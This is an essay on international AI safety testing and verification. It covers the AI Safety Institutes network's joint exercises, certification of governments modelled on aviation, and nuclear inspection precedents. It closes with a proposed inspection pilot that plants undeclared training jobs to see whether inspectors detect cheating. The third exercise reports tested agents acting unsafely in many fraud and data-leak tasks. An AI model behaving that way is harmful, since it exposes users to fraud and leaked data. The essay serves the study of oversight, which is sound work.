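In the second exercise, the institutes translated 6,000 questions on subjects such as privacy and crime. They used one AI model to grade another's answers, then had speakers of each language check the grades. The grades diverged most in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Using the same testing software from the start saved the teams time.

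Agents were harder to judge. In the third exercise, one of the two models tested for fraud and leaks behaved safely in at most 57 per cent of tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35 per cent. The figure in the earlier conversational tests was about 99 per cent, but those tests used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough. The automated graders disagreed with people about a quarter of the time and were usually more lenient. In the hacking tests, the agents hit software faults in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate their ability (UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*). The United States is not listed among the participants, although it helped lead the first exercise.

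None of this required a government to admit a foreign inspector. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, and the network has not reported a joint test of an unreleased frontier model. Its members have shown that they can learn to test models in the same way, which any stricter arrangement would require. ABC Color reports that the Paris Call's signatories plan to base their common testing framework partly on the network's work.

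Access still depends on where the developers are based. When the White House blocked Britain's early access to new models in September, it explained, "Because they're American companies" (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Washington soon relented, but Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

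### Certifying governments

A stricter arrangement would have outsiders check governments and leave each government to check its own companies. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would work in four steps:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. Each state puts them into law and gives a regulator power to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out and large data centres. The authors suggest starting at 10^24 calculations for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre.
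3. The organisation audits the state's laws and its ability to enforce them, and then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Members ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified states. They can also stop selling those states chips.

Civil aviation already works similarly. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If American officials decide a country falls short of the agency's standards, they can stop its airlines from flying to the United States. Few governments see this as an insult to their sovereignty, partly because they want safe planes in their own skies.

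Certification would protect company secrets better than international inspection, because only the home regulator would enter the laboratory. Foreign auditors would instead judge the state's laws and officials, and the state would lose trade if their report was bad. This is close to what ASEAN's norm of non-interference exists to prevent. Under the proposal, the organisation could also require every member to write the trade bans into its own law. Punishment would then be automatic, and a government that wanted to spare a friendly state would have to persuade the other members to change the rules. The paper acknowledges that if a large market left, others might follow.

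The plan's main weakness is that it would be hard to apply to the United States. Few governments legally require developers to evaluate their models, so few could pass a serious audit today. The American government has no licensing system either. If the organisation refused it a certificate, members would have to stop buying American models and products that contain them, and they would be much more likely to lower the standard instead. Import bans would also be hard to enforce, since a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump.

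Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the organisation and use access to their markets to draw in the rest. That could work for countries that sell AI products to the founders, but it would put little pressure on a superpower whose models the founders need.

### Euratom and ABACC

The most demanding arrangement sends a regional body's inspectors into the facilities themselves. Two nuclear agencies have done this for decades.

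France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957. Its inspectors, who are now European Commission officials paid from the EU budget, check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material from its declared use. They have access at all times to the places, records and people involved. A government can send an escort but may not delay them, and if a site refuses entry, the Commission can go to the Court of Justice. Penalties range from a warning to confiscating the material or putting the company under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration.

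Twelve years after the Second World War, France and West Germany accepted these terms for different reasons. West Germany had already promised not to make nuclear weapons on its soil, and shared inspection let it develop nuclear power under the same rules as its neighbours. France was working on a bomb but could accept inspection because the treaty exempts material meant for defence. The United States encouraged both by offering reactors and fuel and accepting Euratom's inspections in place of its own.

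Argentina and Brazil had long been rivals for regional influence. In the 1980s, each had a uranium enrichment plant that international inspectors could not enter, and both rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as unfair to countries without the bomb. After civilian governments replaced military ones in both countries, their presidents began visiting each other's secret plants in 1987. In 1991, the two countries promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

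ABACC, the joint nuclear inspection agency of Brazil and Argentina, sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Most inspectors are specialists from their own country's nuclear institutions, but on a mission they answer only to the agency. The two governments split its budget equally. A separate agreement brought in the IAEA, which also inspects the sites and draws its own conclusions.

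ABACC's members did not have to reveal everything. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende plant, saying it wanted to protect its technology. The two sides agreed that inspectors could examine the pipes and valves around the centrifuges while the machines themselves stayed covered. AI inspectors might similarly query a model on a sealed computer without being able to copy the model.

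Both precedents depended on reciprocity, which most regional bodies could not offer in AI. Southeast Asia has no frontier developer, so ASEAN inspectors could visit data centres in Malaysia but not the laboratories that worry its members. In Europe, the Commission can already evaluate models, but most of the leading ones come from American companies. The closest equivalent of ABACC would be the United States and China inspecting each other's laboratories. That is much harder to imagine, because the American and Chinese armed forces both use AI, whereas Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear weapons to hide.

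### Uranium, chips and copied models

Nuclear inspectors can weigh the material they monitor. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 30. It should have 110 left. If inspectors find only 102, then 8 kilograms are missing, roughly the amount the IAEA assumes someone would need for a first bomb. But a plant that processes eight tonnes a year with a 1 per cent measurement error could lose 80 kilograms without anyone being sure it was missing.

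AI models differ from nuclear material in two important ways. First, stealing plutonium reduces the amount left behind, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged. A large model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can fit on a drive the size of a paperback. Second, capability is harder to measure than mass. Two competent teams got scores almost ten points apart when testing the same model, and a developer can improve a model after inspectors leave by giving it better tools or more training.

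Advanced chips are a better counterpart to plutonium. They are physical objects, only a few companies can make them, and a large training run needs thousands. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal by the researcher Haydn Belfield for a non-proliferation treaty covering the most advanced chips. Inspectors could count chips much as they count fuel rods. But they could not tell from a chip what its owner had used it for, and chips are far easier to move than reactors. Counting chips would also miss stolen models and dangerous models trained with less computing power.

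The politics are less favourable too. Trager and colleagues point out that the nuclear powers shared an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else, whereas the leading AI states want to learn what their rivals' companies can do.

### Extra capacity or outside control

Some smaller states argue that shared testing adds to their sovereignty, because a government that cannot examine a model has little choice about whether to allow it. At a meeting in New Delhi in February, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said small states could not dictate the rules for systems built elsewhere but could turn scientific knowledge into policy (Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026)). She compared this with aviation, where officials need research and simulations before deciding how far apart planes should be on a runway.

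Larger countries can have the same problem. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article, warns that India could become a "rule-taker". The Indian government announced an institute in January 2025 and was still advertising for a director in May 2026. The article calls for a national institute, but joining other countries' tests would help the institute's staff learn faster. Kenya, which has no frontier developer, contributed tasks to the network's third exercise and checked results in Kiswahili, which gave it some say in how testers judge a model in a language its people speak.

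Governments have a precedent for fearing that inspectors will spy on them. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that their spies had worked undercover in the UN teams looking for banned weapons in Iraq. A Chinese official could reasonably worry that inspectors at a laboratory in Hangzhou were spies, and an American official could worry the same about a Chinese inspector in San Francisco. Governments without such laboratories worry more that outsiders will write the standards and then use them to deny market access or technology, a concern Pakistan raised at the Security Council.

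Shared testing addresses the second fear better than the first. A government that helps write a test and keeps the final decision gains expertise while giving up almost nothing. But expertise does not give it access to the model, as Britain found, or the power to act on a bad result. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told the New Delhi meeting that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them.

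### What a pilot would have to show

France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere would be easier places to start than an American laboratory, because their governments belong to the network and signed in Paris. A pilot could involve one of these companies, one data centre, and inspectors from three countries, including one without a large AI developer. The company would give the inspectors an unreleased model, its training records and readings from sensors in the data centre.

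The inspectors would first have to catch cheating. The organisers could secretly plant 20 undeclared training jobs among the ordinary work. Even if the inspectors found all 20, their true detection rate could still be as low as 86 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, so a high-stakes treaty would need more trials. The inspectors should also face months with nothing to find, to test whether they raise false alarms, because a false accusation against a rival could end an agreement.

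The national teams would then test the model separately and compare results. If their conclusions about dangerous abilities differed as much as the first scores did in 2024, governments could not yet base trade penalties on those conclusions.

Security specialists could test whether secrets stay safe by trying to steal the model through the inspectors' own equipment. They could also plant convincing false documents and watch whether any reached a competitor or a foreign ministry.

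The pilot would have to produce at least one unwelcome finding, such as a safeguard that failed in Kiswahili or an incident the company had not reported. The organisers should record whether the regulator made the company fix the problem, and whether the company and its government let the inspectors back in.
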